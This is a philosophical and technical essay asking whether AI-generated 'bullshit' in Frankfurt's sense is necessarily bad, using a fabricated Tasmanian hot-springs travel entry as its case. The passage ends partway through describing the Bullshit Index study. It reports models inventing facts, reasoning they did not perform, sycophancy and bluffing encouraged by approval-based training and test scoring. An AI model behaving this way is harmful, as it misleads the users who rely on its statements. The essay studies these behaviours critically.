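# Is AI-Generated Bullshit Necessarily Bad?

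## What it means to call AI text bullshit

In philosophy, bullshit is speech or text that someone produces without concern for whether it is true. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the word this meaning in his essay *On bullshit* (1986). Since 2020 critics of artificial intelligence have applied it to the output of language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. Outside philosophy the word is an insult, so calling a text bullshit seems to condemn it. Much of the dispute about AI and bullshit is about whether it does, since a text could fit Frankfurt's definition and still be true, useful and harmless.

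An AI-generated travel article about Tasmania shows what the critics have in mind. In July 2025, the Australian tour operator Tasmania Tours published a list on its website of seven hot springs to visit in 2026. One entry recommended Weldborough Hot Springs, in the forests of the island's northeast. Newswav's *AI-generated blog post sends travellers to imaginary Tasmanian hot springs* quotes the entry as describing a "peaceful escape" with pools "rich in therapeutic minerals". Weldborough, a small rural town with a pub and a very cold river, has no hot springs. Ralphs (2026), in *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs*, reported that the pub's owner began getting calls about the springs in September. She was soon taking about five a day, and at least two or three people a day were arriving at her hotel looking for them.

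The company had outsourced its marketing to a third party that used AI. Its owner said that he normally reviewed every post but was abroad when this one went out, and that a small firm has to keep its content fresh to compete with large ones. Saueurs (2026), in *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring*, adds that the same list included Hastings Caves and Thermal Springs, a real place in the south of the island. As far as anyone has reported, nobody checked either entry before publication.

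### Frankfurt's account

Frankfurt sets out to say what bullshit is and how it differs from related concepts, leaving aside its rhetorical uses and misuses. He begins with the philosopher Max Black's account of humbug, which Black defined as deceptive misrepresentation of one's own thoughts, feelings or attitudes that stops short of lying. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who talks about "our great and blessed country" and its divinely guided founders. The orator wants his audience to think of him as a patriot with deep feelings about the nation's origins, and he chooses his sentences to give that impression. He hardly cares what they believe about American history, and he isn't lying, because he isn't trying to make them believe anything about it that he thinks is false.

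Black's account fits the orator well, but Frankfurt thinks it misses the central point, which he illustrates with a story from Fania Pascal, who knew Ludwig Wittgenstein in Cambridge in the 1930s. Pascal had just had her tonsils out, and when Wittgenstein called, she croaked that she felt like a dog that had been run over. He was disgusted and told her that she didn't know what a run-over dog feels like. Frankfurt finds this reaction absurdly intolerant and wonders whether it was a failed joke, but he takes the story at face value. Pascal wasn't lying, since she really did feel bad. Nor had she made a mistake, even a careless one, because she wasn't trying to get anything right. She described how she felt without caring whether the description was accurate. Frankfurt regards this "indifference to how things really are" as the essence of bullshit.

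Suppose a tourist asks three people whether the ferry runs on Sundays. The first believes it does and says so. The second also believes it does but says it doesn't, because he has a room to let. The third has no idea but says yes because he wants to seem helpful. The first is honest and the second is lying, but both answers depend on what they believe about the timetable. The third is a bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense, because he would have said yes whatever the timetable was. He is bullshitting even if the ferry does run on Sundays and his answer is true.

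A central point of Frankfurt's essay is that bullshit "need not be false". He compares it to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy of the real thing, wrong only in how it was made. Bullshit need not be careless either. His plainest examples come from advertising, public relations and politics, where skilled people work tirelessly to get each word right.

Frankfurt's essay also says that the bullshitter always misrepresents what he is up to, because he passes himself off as someone who is trying to convey the truth. Friends in a bull session try out opinions that nobody takes for settled belief, so their talk isn't bullshit, even though a concern with truth does little to constrain it. This condition doesn't seem to fit the Pascal story, because it is hard to see Pascal as hiding anything. Later writers have dealt with this problem by distinguishing hard bullshit, which involves an intention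 to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, from soft bullshit, which does not.

Frankfurt also says that bullshit is unavoidable whenever circumstances require people to talk about things they don't know about. The tour company is in that position because it is a small firm that has to keep producing new travel copy about a whole island. This would be true even if a person wrote the copy.

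### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one word, or fragment of a word, at a time. It assigns a probability to every word or fragment that could come next, given the text so far. The program picks one of the more likely candidates, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pre-training, developers have the model predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. When it predicts badly, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the network (the "weights") to make the next prediction slightly better. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than a hundred independent experts.

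This kind of prediction doesn't require labeling sentences as true or false. A model still learns many correct facts, because people write that Paris is the capital of France far more often than they write that Lyon is. Learning this way stops working for facts that follow no pattern and that few people have written down. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open-source model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three tries, all wrong. The usual technical term for such a false or invented statement is "hallucination".

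Kalai and colleagues also prove that pre-training will produce some hallucinations even if the training text contains no errors. Their argument goes by way of an easier task, that of sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can double as a sorter: count a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and as an error otherwise. On a test made up half of valid statements and half of errors, they show,

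rate of errors in writing ≳ 2 × rate of errors in sorting,

where the sign means "at least roughly", and the approximation holds when there are many more ways to be wrong than right and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Birthdays meet the first condition, with 364 wrong dates for each right one. Nothing about a date shows that it is the right one, so a model that has seen too little about a person will sort badly and must therefore write badly. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, one should expect the model to invent at least a fifth of the birthdays it gives.

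The second stage, post-training, turns the predictor into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to the rewarded ones. The reward may come from people, who rate the answers or choose the better of two, or from a program that checks whether a mathematical answer or a piece of code is right. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes post-training towards the values in a written "constitution" and mentions paid workers who select the answers they prefer.

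Human raters may prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one, but a checked answer is rewarded only if it is correct, so the facts have some influence on what the model writes in subjects where developers can check. Even there, the scoring can encourage bluffing. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. Developers who tune their models to such tests will get models that guess, much as students do in exams.

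Many current systems also write out intermediate steps before they answer, and many can search the web, consult databases or run other programs, whose results are added to the text the model is continuing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement still credits pre-training and reinforcement learning, and features browsing and computer use prominently among the model's skills. A model that has just retrieved a page about the Weld River no longer depends on what it absorbed in training. This helps, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists false statements among the things that current systems cannot avoid with very high reliability.

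A language model that writes one word at a time may still do more internally than associate words. Kalai and colleagues point out that people also speak one word at a time. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers examined the internal activity of a Claude model as it completed a rhyming couplet, and found that the model had a rhyme word ready before it began the line. When they suppressed that word, "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

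When the same researchers asked the model for the square root of 0.64, the steps it wrote down matched steps they could detect inside it. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes reported a calculation of which they could find no trace. Anthropic, the model's developer, called this bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense, because the model had come up with just any answer. If that is right, the word can apply to some of a model's sentences and not others.

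### The charge and an early reply

The charge is older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. In Nautilus' *Welcome to the Next Level of Bullshit* (2020), the philosopher Raphaël Millière described OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3 as an "artificial bullshit engine". He granted that it had no intention to deceive, but said that, like a human bullshitter, it had no intrinsic concern for truth or falsity. At the end of the article, he had GPT-3 complete the first sentence of Frankfurt's essay. One of several results began, "Bullshitting is not always wrong, though sometimes it can be harmful." Millière called this more bullshit, and added that it rang true.

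In 2024, the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater made the full case that the output of programs like ChatGPT is bullshit, even when it is accurate, because developers design the programs to produce convincing text and the programs cannot care whether it is true. Computer scientists have since tried to measure bullshit as Frankfurt defined it, for example in *Machine Bullshit* (2025).

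In December 2022, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called ChatGPT the greatest bullshitter ever, but said in the same piece that it could be extremely useful, for instance to a programmer who can easily test whether a suggested correction works. The following month, in The Markup's interview *Decoding the Hype About AI*, Narayanan said they meant the word "not in a normative sense but in a relatively precise sense". He explained that developers had trained the model to produce plausible text, and that true statements were often a side effect.

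One can coherently call AI text bullshit without condemning it, though it is fair to doubt whether anyone can use the word so neutrally. In ordinary English it condemns, and Frankfurt himself thought bullshit a greater enemy of the truth than lies. But his definition concerns the producer's relation to the truth, and it leaves open what the text is like, what it achieves and whom it hurts. Arguing from "this is bullshit" to "this is bad" therefore requires a further premise, which will depend on what "bad" means.

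Narayanan's description is also dated, because he was speaking about a 2022 chatbot. Training on checked answers and routine web access played a smaller role then than they do now. It is unclear whether truth is still only a side effect in a model that trains on checked answers and reads sources before it writes, and the answer may be different for a proof than for a travel blog.

### Five ways for a text to be bad

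A person who calls a text bad may mean that it is false, that it is worthless to read, that it is ineffective at achieving a stated purpose for a stated party, that someone did wrong by producing it or passing it on, or that it does harm. These faults often occur together, but each can occur alone.

A statement can be false without being careless or harmful. An encyclopedia gives a mountain's height according to the best survey of the day, and a later survey finds the figure two metres too high. The entry was false, but its author had taken every care, it told readers roughly what they wanted to know, and the error harmed no one.

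A designer wants to see how a column of type will look on a page, so she has a language model write eighty words about the weather. The sentences are all true, but none are worth reading. She only needs them to fill the column, and she deletes them afterward.

The secretary of a local history society writes an accurate and rather charming invitation to a lecture, but nobody comes, so the invitation was useless for attracting an audience.

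A reporter close to his deadline can't be bothered to find out how many people went to the village fair. He writes "about four hundred" and happens to be right. His figure is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense even though it is true. The report is useful to his readers and hurts no one, but most people would say he shouldn't have presented a guess as something he had found out. Someone who thinks only outcomes matter will resist this judgment, and it does need an argument.

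Text can cause harm without having any of the other faults. A guidebook writer visits a real hot spring, checks every detail and describes it so well that crowds come and ruin its banks, which nobody had reason to foresee. The description is true and well written, and it served its purpose.

The Weldborough entry was bad in several of these ways. It was false, and without the springs it had little worth. It was effective at drawing visitors, since Saueurs reports that a party of 24 drivers from the mainland made a detour for the springs, but it failed completely as a guide for them. Whether anyone did wrong depends on how much checking the company and its contractor owed their readers, and the company owner's habit of reviewing posts suggests he thought they owed some. The harm was modest. Travellers lost time, and the company told CNN that online abuse and the damage to its name had been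 "soul-destroying", though Ralphs writes that the pub's owner found the mistake quite funny. The tourism researcher Anne Hardy warned that mistakes by AI could be extremely dangerous on Tasmania's remote walks, which have no services or phone coverage.

Cases like this make it seem easier than it is to conclude that text is bad because it is bullshit. The entry for Hastings apparently came from the same contractor and the same kind of software, with the same lack of review, so if one entry was bullshit, the other was too. Yet the place exists, and a reader who went there would have found warm water. It is hard to say what was bad about recommending it, other than how the recommendation was produced.

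### The order of judgement

Someone who has to judge an AI text, or a use of AI to write texts, can take the questions in this order.

1. Does the label apply? On Frankfurt's account this is a question about how the text came about. Other accounts make it a question about features of the text itself.
2. Is the text any good? Truth and worth both belong here, and a reader can often assess them without knowing who or what wrote the text.
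3. Does it serve its purpose? The answer means little until one has said which purpose, and whose.
4. Has anyone done wrong? This concerns the people and institutions that produced the text, published it or vouched for it.
5. Does it do harm? One has to ask to whom, and compared with what they would otherwise have read or done.

Purpose comes before wrongdoing because the care that people owe depends on what a text is for. Somebody probably had a duty to check that the hot springs existed, but nobody had a duty to check the designer's eighty words about the weather. Harm is a separate step because careful people sometimes cause it and careless people sometimes don't.

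AI text raises different problems in education and publishing. A teacher usually sets an essay to make the student practise thinking, so even a true and well-written text from a language model can defeat the purpose. A publisher's readers need the text itself, and like the drivers on the road to Weldborough, they often can't check it until they have acted on it.

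## Deciding whether a language model's text counts as bullshit

The argument that Hicks, Humphries and Slater made in 2024 has four steps, and much of the later debate consists of replies to it.

1. Developers design language models to produce text that reads as if a person had written it. They do not design them to represent the world.
2. Liars and people who hallucinate both have some relation to the truth that such a model lacks. So a model that writes something false is neither lying nor hallucinating.
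3. Text produced without concern for its truth is bullshit, and a model has no such concern. So its output is at least soft bullshit, which requires no intention to mislead.
4. If its design gives a model something like intentions, they include an intention to pass for something it isn't. In that case its output is hard bullshit.

In the first step, Hicks, Humphries and Slater infer from next-word prediction that a model's goal, so far as it has one, is to produce human-like text. They grant that this may make the model right more often than chance would, but they don't think that keeps its text from being bullshit. A human bullshitter also gets a good deal right, partly because some truth makes the rest more convincing.

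On the usual definition, to lie is to tell someone what you believe to be false so that they will believe it. To hallucinate is to have an experience as if of something that isn't there, and one reason to reject the word "hallucination" is that a language model perceives nothing. A better reason is that the word suggests a breakdown, when the same process writes both false and true sentences. Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, also objects that the word treats errors as defects in a thing that usually works. Saying that a model "hallucinates" can also make the company behind it sound unlucky rather than responsible, and this worry about blame gives Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* its title.

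The same process does produce a language model's true and false statements, which fits the proof by Kalai and colleagues that pre-training yields some errors even from error-free text. But this doesn't establish that the errors are bullshit. A weather forecaster uses the same methods on the days she is right and the days she is wrong. If she forecasts sun and it rains, she has made a mistake, but she hasn't lied, hallucinated or bullshitted. The second step doesn't rule out that a language model's errors are mistakes of the same kind.

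The third step is an argument that a model is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, then it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it does have intentions, they come from its design, which is meant to produce convincing text.

The problem with the first case is that a rock has no intentions either. Hicks, Humphries and Slater acknowledge this and reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text, seems to make statements of its own, and is designed in a way that makes it good at convincing people. That distinguishes ChatGPT from a rock, but a railway departure board also produces text, makes statements about trains and cares about nothing. It would be odd to call "10.52, platform 4" bullshit, because engineers designed the board to show where the trains go. The absence of a mind therefore isn't enough to make text bullshit. The difference between the board and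 the chatbot has to lie in what people designed each to do, so the whole case depends on the first step.

The fourth step is more speculative, as Hicks, Humphries and Slater acknowledge. They offer two ways a program might have intentions. First, training resembles artificial selection, which can give a thing a function, and some philosophers connect such functions with the intentions of people and animals. Second, one can take what Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance and describe a system as wanting and believing things because this helps to predict what it will do. Either way, they think ChatGPT's aim would be to seem like an ordinary person in conversation, with beliefs and purposes, and this would mislead people about what it is trying to do.

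Imitation does not always involve deception. An actor can imitate a doctor without trying to make anyone believe he is one, and most people who use a chatbot know it is a program. The intentional stance also gives different results for different questions. If a model has learned arithmetic from checked answers, we can best predict its sums by supposing that it wants to get them right. When someone asks it for a stranger's birthday, we may predict its answer better by supposing that it wants to produce a plausible date.

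### Which premises have aged

The first step is partly a claim about particular products, and the evidence for it came from 2023. A lawyer had filed a brief in which ChatGPT had invented most of the cases. Researchers who asked ChatGPT for evidence on a biological subject got five references, none to a real paper. Hicks, Humphries and Slater also considered connecting the model to a database, a search engine or a calculating program to fix the problem, and reported that this didn't work very well. With access to the mathematical software Wolfram Alpha, ChatGPT did only moderately better on simple math questions, and it often failed to put a problem in a form the software could accept. They also doubted that OpenAI's plan to train models to reason step by step would completely solve the problem.

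That doubt was justified, since current systems still make things up. But search, tools, step-by-step reasoning and training on checked answers are now routine.

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, usefully describes the difference by asking how a fact could correct a sentence. The sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" may come from a calibrated instrument, with logs and standards that would expose an error. It may also come from a model that has only text to go on and produces the number because reports of that kind tend to contain such numbers. The model's sentence could be true, but nothing about the sample could have changed it.

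When a model writes code, runs it, reads the error message and revises the code, the facts do affect its answer. The same is true when a model looks something up and finds the right record. Reynolds lists ways in which a search can fail: the index may be out of date, the software may fetch only half a record, or it may match the wording of a question but miss the content. In such cases the search supplies nothing, and Reynolds calls it "decorative".

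Training on checked answers works differently. During training, a proof checker or a set of tests detects errors, and the model changes in response. Once training ends, the model can't get new facts this way, so a model that learned arithmetic through such training can't verify today's figure in the accounts. But the corrections were aimed at the right answer, and they still affect the model's later answers.

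When developers reward a model only for proofs that pass a checker, a convincing but wrong proof gets no reward, so they aren't designing the model merely to convince. The first step of the argument is therefore now false for questions whose proofs can be checked this way.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater had a further reply about databases, which applies even when the links work well. They said that the model uses what it finds to make its answer more convincing, and isn't really attempting to pass on information. One can test this claim in cases where the two aims conflict, such as when a record contradicts what the user plainly expects. If a system reliably reports the record in those cases, it is hard to see what it would mean to say that it only aims to convince.

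Training a model only to predict can also lead it to represent things that nobody designed it to represent. Researchers trained a model, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and found that it had developed an internal representation of the board. When they altered that representation, the model's output changed. Reynolds warns against reading too much into this experiment, because the sequence of moves in Othello completely determines the position. Travel writing, by contrast, doesn't completely determine where Tasmania's hot springs are.

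### Whether a program can be indifferent

Some writers object that the label treats a program as something that could care about truth but doesn't. Tigard (2025) argues in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm* that recent accounts conclude too quickly that language models are bullshitting. The models' output may resemble bullshit because it lacks concern for truth, but they have none of the intentions and aims that Frankfurt attributes to human bullshitters. *Large language models as cognitive shortcuts* similarly objects that the word presumes agency and motivated indifference, whereas a model has learned from text and feedback to produce sequences of signs.

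If models lack intentions, that is a good reason not to call them hard bullshitters, but it doesn't count against the claim about soft bullshit. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, criticises several of the early replies, including Tigard's, for not addressing the argument as stated or addressing only part of it. A defender of Tigard could answer that Frankfurt required the bullshitter to misrepresent what he is up to, so anyone who drops this requirement is talking about something else, though the Pascal story supports the looser reading.

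Tigard also suggests that if people get tangible benefits from these systems and no harm results, there may be no need to stop them. This may well be right, but it is a reason not to mind the output, and someone who thinks the output is bullshit can agree with Tigard.

A more radical objection is that there are no statements for a model to be indifferent about. Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that models can't plausibly have the right ones. Even if this is correct, it is little help in judging a published text. The company put the entry on its website as a description of Weldborough, and the 24 drivers who made a detour there knew what "hot springs" meant and took the entry as a statement about the place.

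Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, looks for a definition that avoids the worry that models may not say anything if they have no intentions. Wind in the trees can sound like "shhh" without telling anyone to be quiet, and stones on a beach that happen to form the word "hi" greet nobody. But models produce sentences in answer to questions, as their developers designed them to. Fisher therefore defines "mindless bullshitting" as issuing propositional content in response to a fact-seeking prompt "without having assessed that content for truth or falsity". This definition depends on whether a model has a procedure for checking, not on its attitude.

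The restriction to fact-seeking prompts usefully excludes text requested for other purposes. A person who asks for a story doesn't want reliable information, so the story isn't bullshit for failing to provide any. The same is true of the eighty words about the weather that the designer needed to fill a column. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) similarly argues that a chatbot's apology isn't bullshit in Frankfurt's exact sense, because nobody expects an apology to track truth as an assertion should. One could, however, broaden the sense to cover an apology made with no regard for who did what.

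Fisher's definition also allows a model to bullshit on one occasion and not on another. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond, though she knew of no such event. ChatGPT replied that it happened in the summer of 1992, at a garden party or similar event, and that Major came out of the water soaked and smiling. When she repeated the request in November, ChatGPT replied that there was no record of the incident and that she might be misremembering. It looked as though ChatGPT had begun to check its answers, but Fisher notes that other users could still get false stories from the same or similar requests.

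Fisher then describes guardrails that would stop a model from bullshitting. Software could compare a draft with reference texts and remove or flag whatever looked wrong. It could also recognise a factual question and direct the user to an authoritative source, pass a calculation to Wolfram Alpha, or retrieve a statement from elsewhere instead of generating one. Such a system could avoid bullshitting even if some of its answers were false and its sources were poor, just as a woman who repeats what she read in a bad newspaper isn't bullshitting. Fisher adds that a system that checked its drafts and released only the false ones would be doing something like lying.

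This seems too lenient about weak checks. Suppose the software behind the Weldborough entry had searched for the town, found a page about the pub, and included the hot springs anyway. It would have made some attempt at verification, but the attempt couldn't have affected the answer. A check should count only if its result could change what the software writes.

The definition is also too strict. A child who learned her multiplication tables with a teacher correcting her can say that seven times eight is fifty-six without assessing anything, and she isn't bullshitting. A model that learned arithmetic from checked answers is in a similar position when it answers without running a calculator.

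We can avoid both problems by asking whether the system is truth-tracking on the question at hand, meaning that its answer would probably have been different if the facts had been different. The product of seven and eight couldn't have been different, so in arithmetic the test is whether the system would have given a different, correct answer to a different problem. This test keeps the best feature of Fisher's proposal, which is that we can apply it without deciding whether a program has a mind.

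### Whether all of the output is bullshit

In a 2025 reply to Hicks, Humphries and Slater, Gunkel and Coghlan agree that language models produce bullshit at least some of the time. They object to explaining this by the model's indifference and prefer an output-based account, on which a text is bullshit because of features of the text itself. In *Output first*, Wyatt finds three reasons for this position in their reply.

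One reason to define bullshit by features of the text rather than by indifference to truth is that models fine-tuned for correctness appear to track truth, so calling them wholly indifferent is misleading. Yet these models sometimes write bullshit too. This is hard to explain if bullshit depends on indifference, but an output-based account can explain it by flaws such as "falsity, exaggeration, illogicality, damning shallowness, and pseudo-profundity". Another reason is that comparing models with human bullshitters makes them seem too much like people. A person who doesn't care whether a remark is true could have cared, but it is highly contentious whether a model could.

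Their remaining reason is that an account of bullshit should be selective. Wyatt illustrates this with two cases. He asks ChatGPT for five recent articles on a philosophical theory of truth, and it lists articles that don't exist. He also asks Claude to review a draft of his own, and it finds significant flaws that he had missed. It would be natural to call the list bullshit, but Hicks, Humphries and Slater have to call the review bullshit too, which few people would do.

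They could reply that a review can be useful and still be bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, just as a perfect counterfeit is still a counterfeit. The contrast between the two cases shows that the word "bullshit" applies to fewer things in ordinary use than in Frankfurt's technical sense.

The point about fine-tuning is harder to answer because it concerns facts about the models. But it counts more against a blanket verdict than against process-based accounts as such, and Wyatt allows that a more sophisticated process-based account might answer this point and also meet the demand for selectivity. Truth-tracking seems the right basis for such an account. It would let us treat the Claude model's square root, which Anthropic's researchers could trace, differently from the cosines for which they found no calculation.

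Calling a language model's text bullshit need not make the model seem like a person. If a departure board shows the same platform whatever the trains do, one can say that it no longer tracks the trains without attributing an attitude to it.

### What a model is for

Routledge objects that chatbots lack the truth-threatening motive that bullshit requires. In *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025), a short version of his case, he argues that Frankfurt's project was a moral one. Social institutions depend on respect for truth, and the bullshitter threatens that respect by pursuing an ulterior motive without regard for what is true. "Remove that motive and the concept collapses and loses its moral bite," Routledge writes. Someone rehearsing a play or singing a song is indifferent to the truth of the words but is hardly bullshitting. Chatbots do have biases, he says, some cultural and some due to their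 owners, but bias needn't involve indifference to truth.

The actor and the singer show that indifference to truth isn't enough to make something bullshit. But the reason may be that neither is answering a factual question, rather than that they lack a motive. If a tourist asks whether the ferry runs on Sundays and someone replies with a line from a song, letting him believe it's a real answer, he has grounds for complaint that a concert audience doesn't. Fisher's restriction to fact-seeking prompts excludes the actor and the singer without any reference to motives.

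Routledge makes a better point about the word's moral force. Frankfurt's bullshitter is a person who could have cared about the truth and had his own reason for not caring. A program without motives may fit a weaker definition, but it can't deserve the blame the word implies. If anyone deserves blame for its text, it is a person or an institution.

Routledge also challenges the claim about design that Hicks, Humphries and Slater start from. Saying that a model is for producing convincing text attributes a function to it, and philosophers disagree about what functions are. Routledge distinguishes several accounts, drawing on Larry Wright's 1973 work on functions and on Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas's work on the functions of artefacts. For Wright, roughly, a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but animals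 have hearts because of the pumping. For Houkes and Vermaas, very roughly, an artefact has a function relative to a plan for using it if people have good reason to think it can do what the plan requires.

We can't infer a language model's function from how it chooses words on either account. On Wright's, we would have to ask why developers ended up with a model that behaves this way. If they reinforced whatever pleased the people who rated its answers, then pleasing them is part of its function, and if they reinforced whatever passed a proof checker, then being right is also part of its function. On an account like Houkes and Vermaas's, the model may have one function for a designer who needs text to fill a column and another for a programmer who needs working code.

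Routledge compares a language model to a compass to distinguish how a thing works from what it is for. A compass needle responds only to the earth's magnetic field, not to geographic north, but it helps people find geographic north. Similarly, a model continuing the phrase "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" picks the most probable word, and that word makes the sentence true. The accuracy of this indirect tracking depends on the training data and fine-tuning, but Routledge thinks it is misleading to call a model that does this indifferent to truth.

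The comparison works for Juliet, because if Shakespeare had called the play *Romeo and Rosaline*, people would have used that title for four centuries, and the model would use it too. It works much less well for Weldborough, because a model trained on little text about a small town may well produce the same sentence whether or not the town has hot springs.

People who use a compass also know a good deal about when to trust it. Maps give the difference between magnetic and true north, and sailors know to keep a compass away from iron. But a chatbot's answer about an obscure village can look just like its answer about Shakespeare. The comparison with a compass is a good reply to the claim that all of a model's output is indifferent to truth, but it doesn't help a reader tell which parts of the output are indifferent to it.

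### Where a motive could come from

Defenders of the label can agree that a program has no motives and look for them in the people around it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater describe a student who hands in an essay written by ChatGPT. The student wants to convince the reader that an interested and attentive person wrote it, and isn't trying to convey the truth or hide it. This makes the student a bullshitter by Frankfurt's strictest standard, with the program as the instrument. Hicks, Humphries and Slater think ChatGPT is more than an instrument because, unlike a pen, it can write an essay unaided, so they call it a "bullshit machine".

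Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that a student who cared about accuracy wouldn't use a program notorious for inventing sources. Their argument is convincing about the student they describe, but less so about users in general. It was fair in 2023, but people now also use these systems to find sources and check claims. A student might use one because she cares about accuracy, and then read everything it cites.

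We can also ask whether the developers care about truth, and they seem to have every reason to. The Bachelor's *Humility and hallucinations* (2026) raises this as an objection to the charge of bullshit, since a model that didn't reliably return true answers wouldn't be useful and couldn't sustain an industry worth trillions of dollars. The paper finds a subtle error in this objection by looking at how developers train models. Training can indeed reward something other than what developers want, and the rewards shape the model.

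*The Polite Liar* (2025) generalizes this, arguing that any process that generates assertions and rewards them for appearing convincing, whether or not they are accurate, functions like bullshit. The result is "bullshit without bullshitter", which nobody need have intended. Reynolds describes the mechanism in more neutral terms. A model trained on people's ratings can become very good at tracking what the raters approve of, while its readers judge its statements by whether they are true. The clearest case is sycophancy, where a model agrees with or flatters its user. *Machine Bullshit* reports that training on human feedback is associated with greater indifference to truth, by the paper's own measure.

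Training a model on approval can therefore shape its answers as a motive would. The model may answer for much the same reason as the man who wanted to seem helpful about the Sunday ferry, even if it wants nothing. Routledge may be right that chatbots have no motives if a motive requires a mind, but that doesn't make the tourist any better off.

However, the answers raters approve of are often true, because raters usually mark down answers they can see are wrong. Reynolds expects this kind of training to improve accuracy mainly where raters have evidence about the facts. For example, a rater who cooks can reward a sound recipe, but hardly any rater knows whether a small town in Tasmania has hot springs. The argument from approval is therefore strongest for questions that raters can't judge and developers don't check in some other way.

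### A short procedure

Only some of what language models write counts as bullshit. Three questions help to decide whether a text that someone offers as fact does.

1. **Whose indifference is in question?** It may be the model's, the developer's or the user's, and the answers can differ. A user who passes on a text without caring whether it is true is bullshitting, even if the model arrived at it by a sound method. That a model cannot care settles nothing, since a departure board cannot care either.
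2. **Does anyone conceal the indifference?** If someone intends readers to think that the producer tried to get the facts right, when nobody did, the text is hard bullshit. Without such an intention it is at most soft bullshit. Fluent prose is not evidence of an intention to mislead.
3. **Does the system track truth on this kind of question?** The system includes any search tools, programs and human checks that could have changed the answer. The kind of question should be narrow: "Does this small town have hot springs?" is better than "Is it good at geography?"

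The third question matters most to a reader. Landes illustrates why with an imaginary friend who likes to pretend he has insomnia. If the friend always understates how long he slept, and says three hours, a listener who knows his habit learns that he slept longer. If he has no idea how long he slept and says three hours because it sounds low, the listener learns nothing about how long he slept. Like this second answer, text that doesn't track truth may be right, but a reader needs some other reason to believe it.

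On the available evidence, the Weldborough entry was soft bullshit. Nothing suggests that its content depended on the facts, and no one has reported an intention to mislead readers about how it was written.

The entry for Hastings Caves and Thermal Springs is less clear. Hastings is an established attraction, and if enough people have written about its warm water, a model's description of it may well track truth. In that case the model's text wasn't bullshit. But the contractor was still bullshitting if they published it without caring whether the place existed.

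## Measuring how far a model disregards truth

Indifference to truth is hard to observe directly, but it should have measurable effects. If a model is indifferent, what it tells users should have little to do with the answer it would choose if the same question were on a test. In *Machine Bullshit*, computer scientists at Princeton and Berkeley quantify this with a score they call the Bullshit Index.

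### The Bullshit Index

The index uses two numbers for each statement. The first, *p*, is the probability the model assigns to the statement being true, which stands for the model's belief. The second, *y*, is 1 if the model's answer to the user is that the statement is true and 0 if the answer is that it is false.

To estimate *p*, the researchers put a multiple-choice question to the model, such as whether a certain vacuum cleaner has a certain filter. They told it to reply with a single digit, 1 for yes or 2 for no. They took the probability it assigned to the "yes" digit as its belief. To find *y*, they had a language model read the assistant's reply to the customer and record what it had claimed. Then

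BI = 1 − |*r*|, where *r* = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(*q*(1 − *q*)).

Here μ₁ is the average belief in statements the model called true, μ₀ is the average belief in those it called false, σ is the standard deviation of all beliefs, and *q* is the share of statements the model called true. The quantity *r* is the ordinary correlation between belief and claim. It runs from −1 to 1, so the index runs from 0 to 1.

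Suppose three assistants run on the same model and tell tourists which of four towns have hot springs.

| Town | Model's probability of hot springs | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | yes | yes | no |
| Second | 0.8 | yes | no | no |
| Third | 0.2 | no | no | yes |
| Fourth | 0.1 | no | yes | yes |
| **Bullshit Index** | | **0.01** | **1** | **0.01** |

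For Assistant A, the average belief is 0.85 where it said yes and 0.15 where it said no. The difference is 0.7, σ is about 0.354, and *q* is one half, so the correlation *r* is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. For Assistant B, both averages are 0.5, so *r* is 0 and the index is 1, the highest possible value.

Assistant C always says the opposite of what the model rates as likely, and it scores as low as Assistant A because the formula ignores the sign of *r*. The researchers intended this because a liar isn't indifferent to the truth. They use the sign to tell liars from honest speakers. They also intended honest mistakes to score low. If the first town turns out to have no hot springs, Assistant A still scores 0.01, because it reported what the model had rated as likely.

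A low index doesn't show that a model is honest or right. For a model to track the truth, the facts must influence the model, and its estimate of what is true must influence what it writes. The index measures only how much the estimate influences the writing.

### Training for approval

The researchers used the index to find out what happens when developers train a model to please its users. They took 1,200 scenarios from the Marketplace dataset, in which an assistant helps a customer choose between three products. The assistant may know the products' features, but the customer sees only the prices and asks for one particular feature. The researchers made three versions of each scenario: one in which the cheapest product had the feature, one in which it didn't, and one in which the assistant had no information about whether it did.

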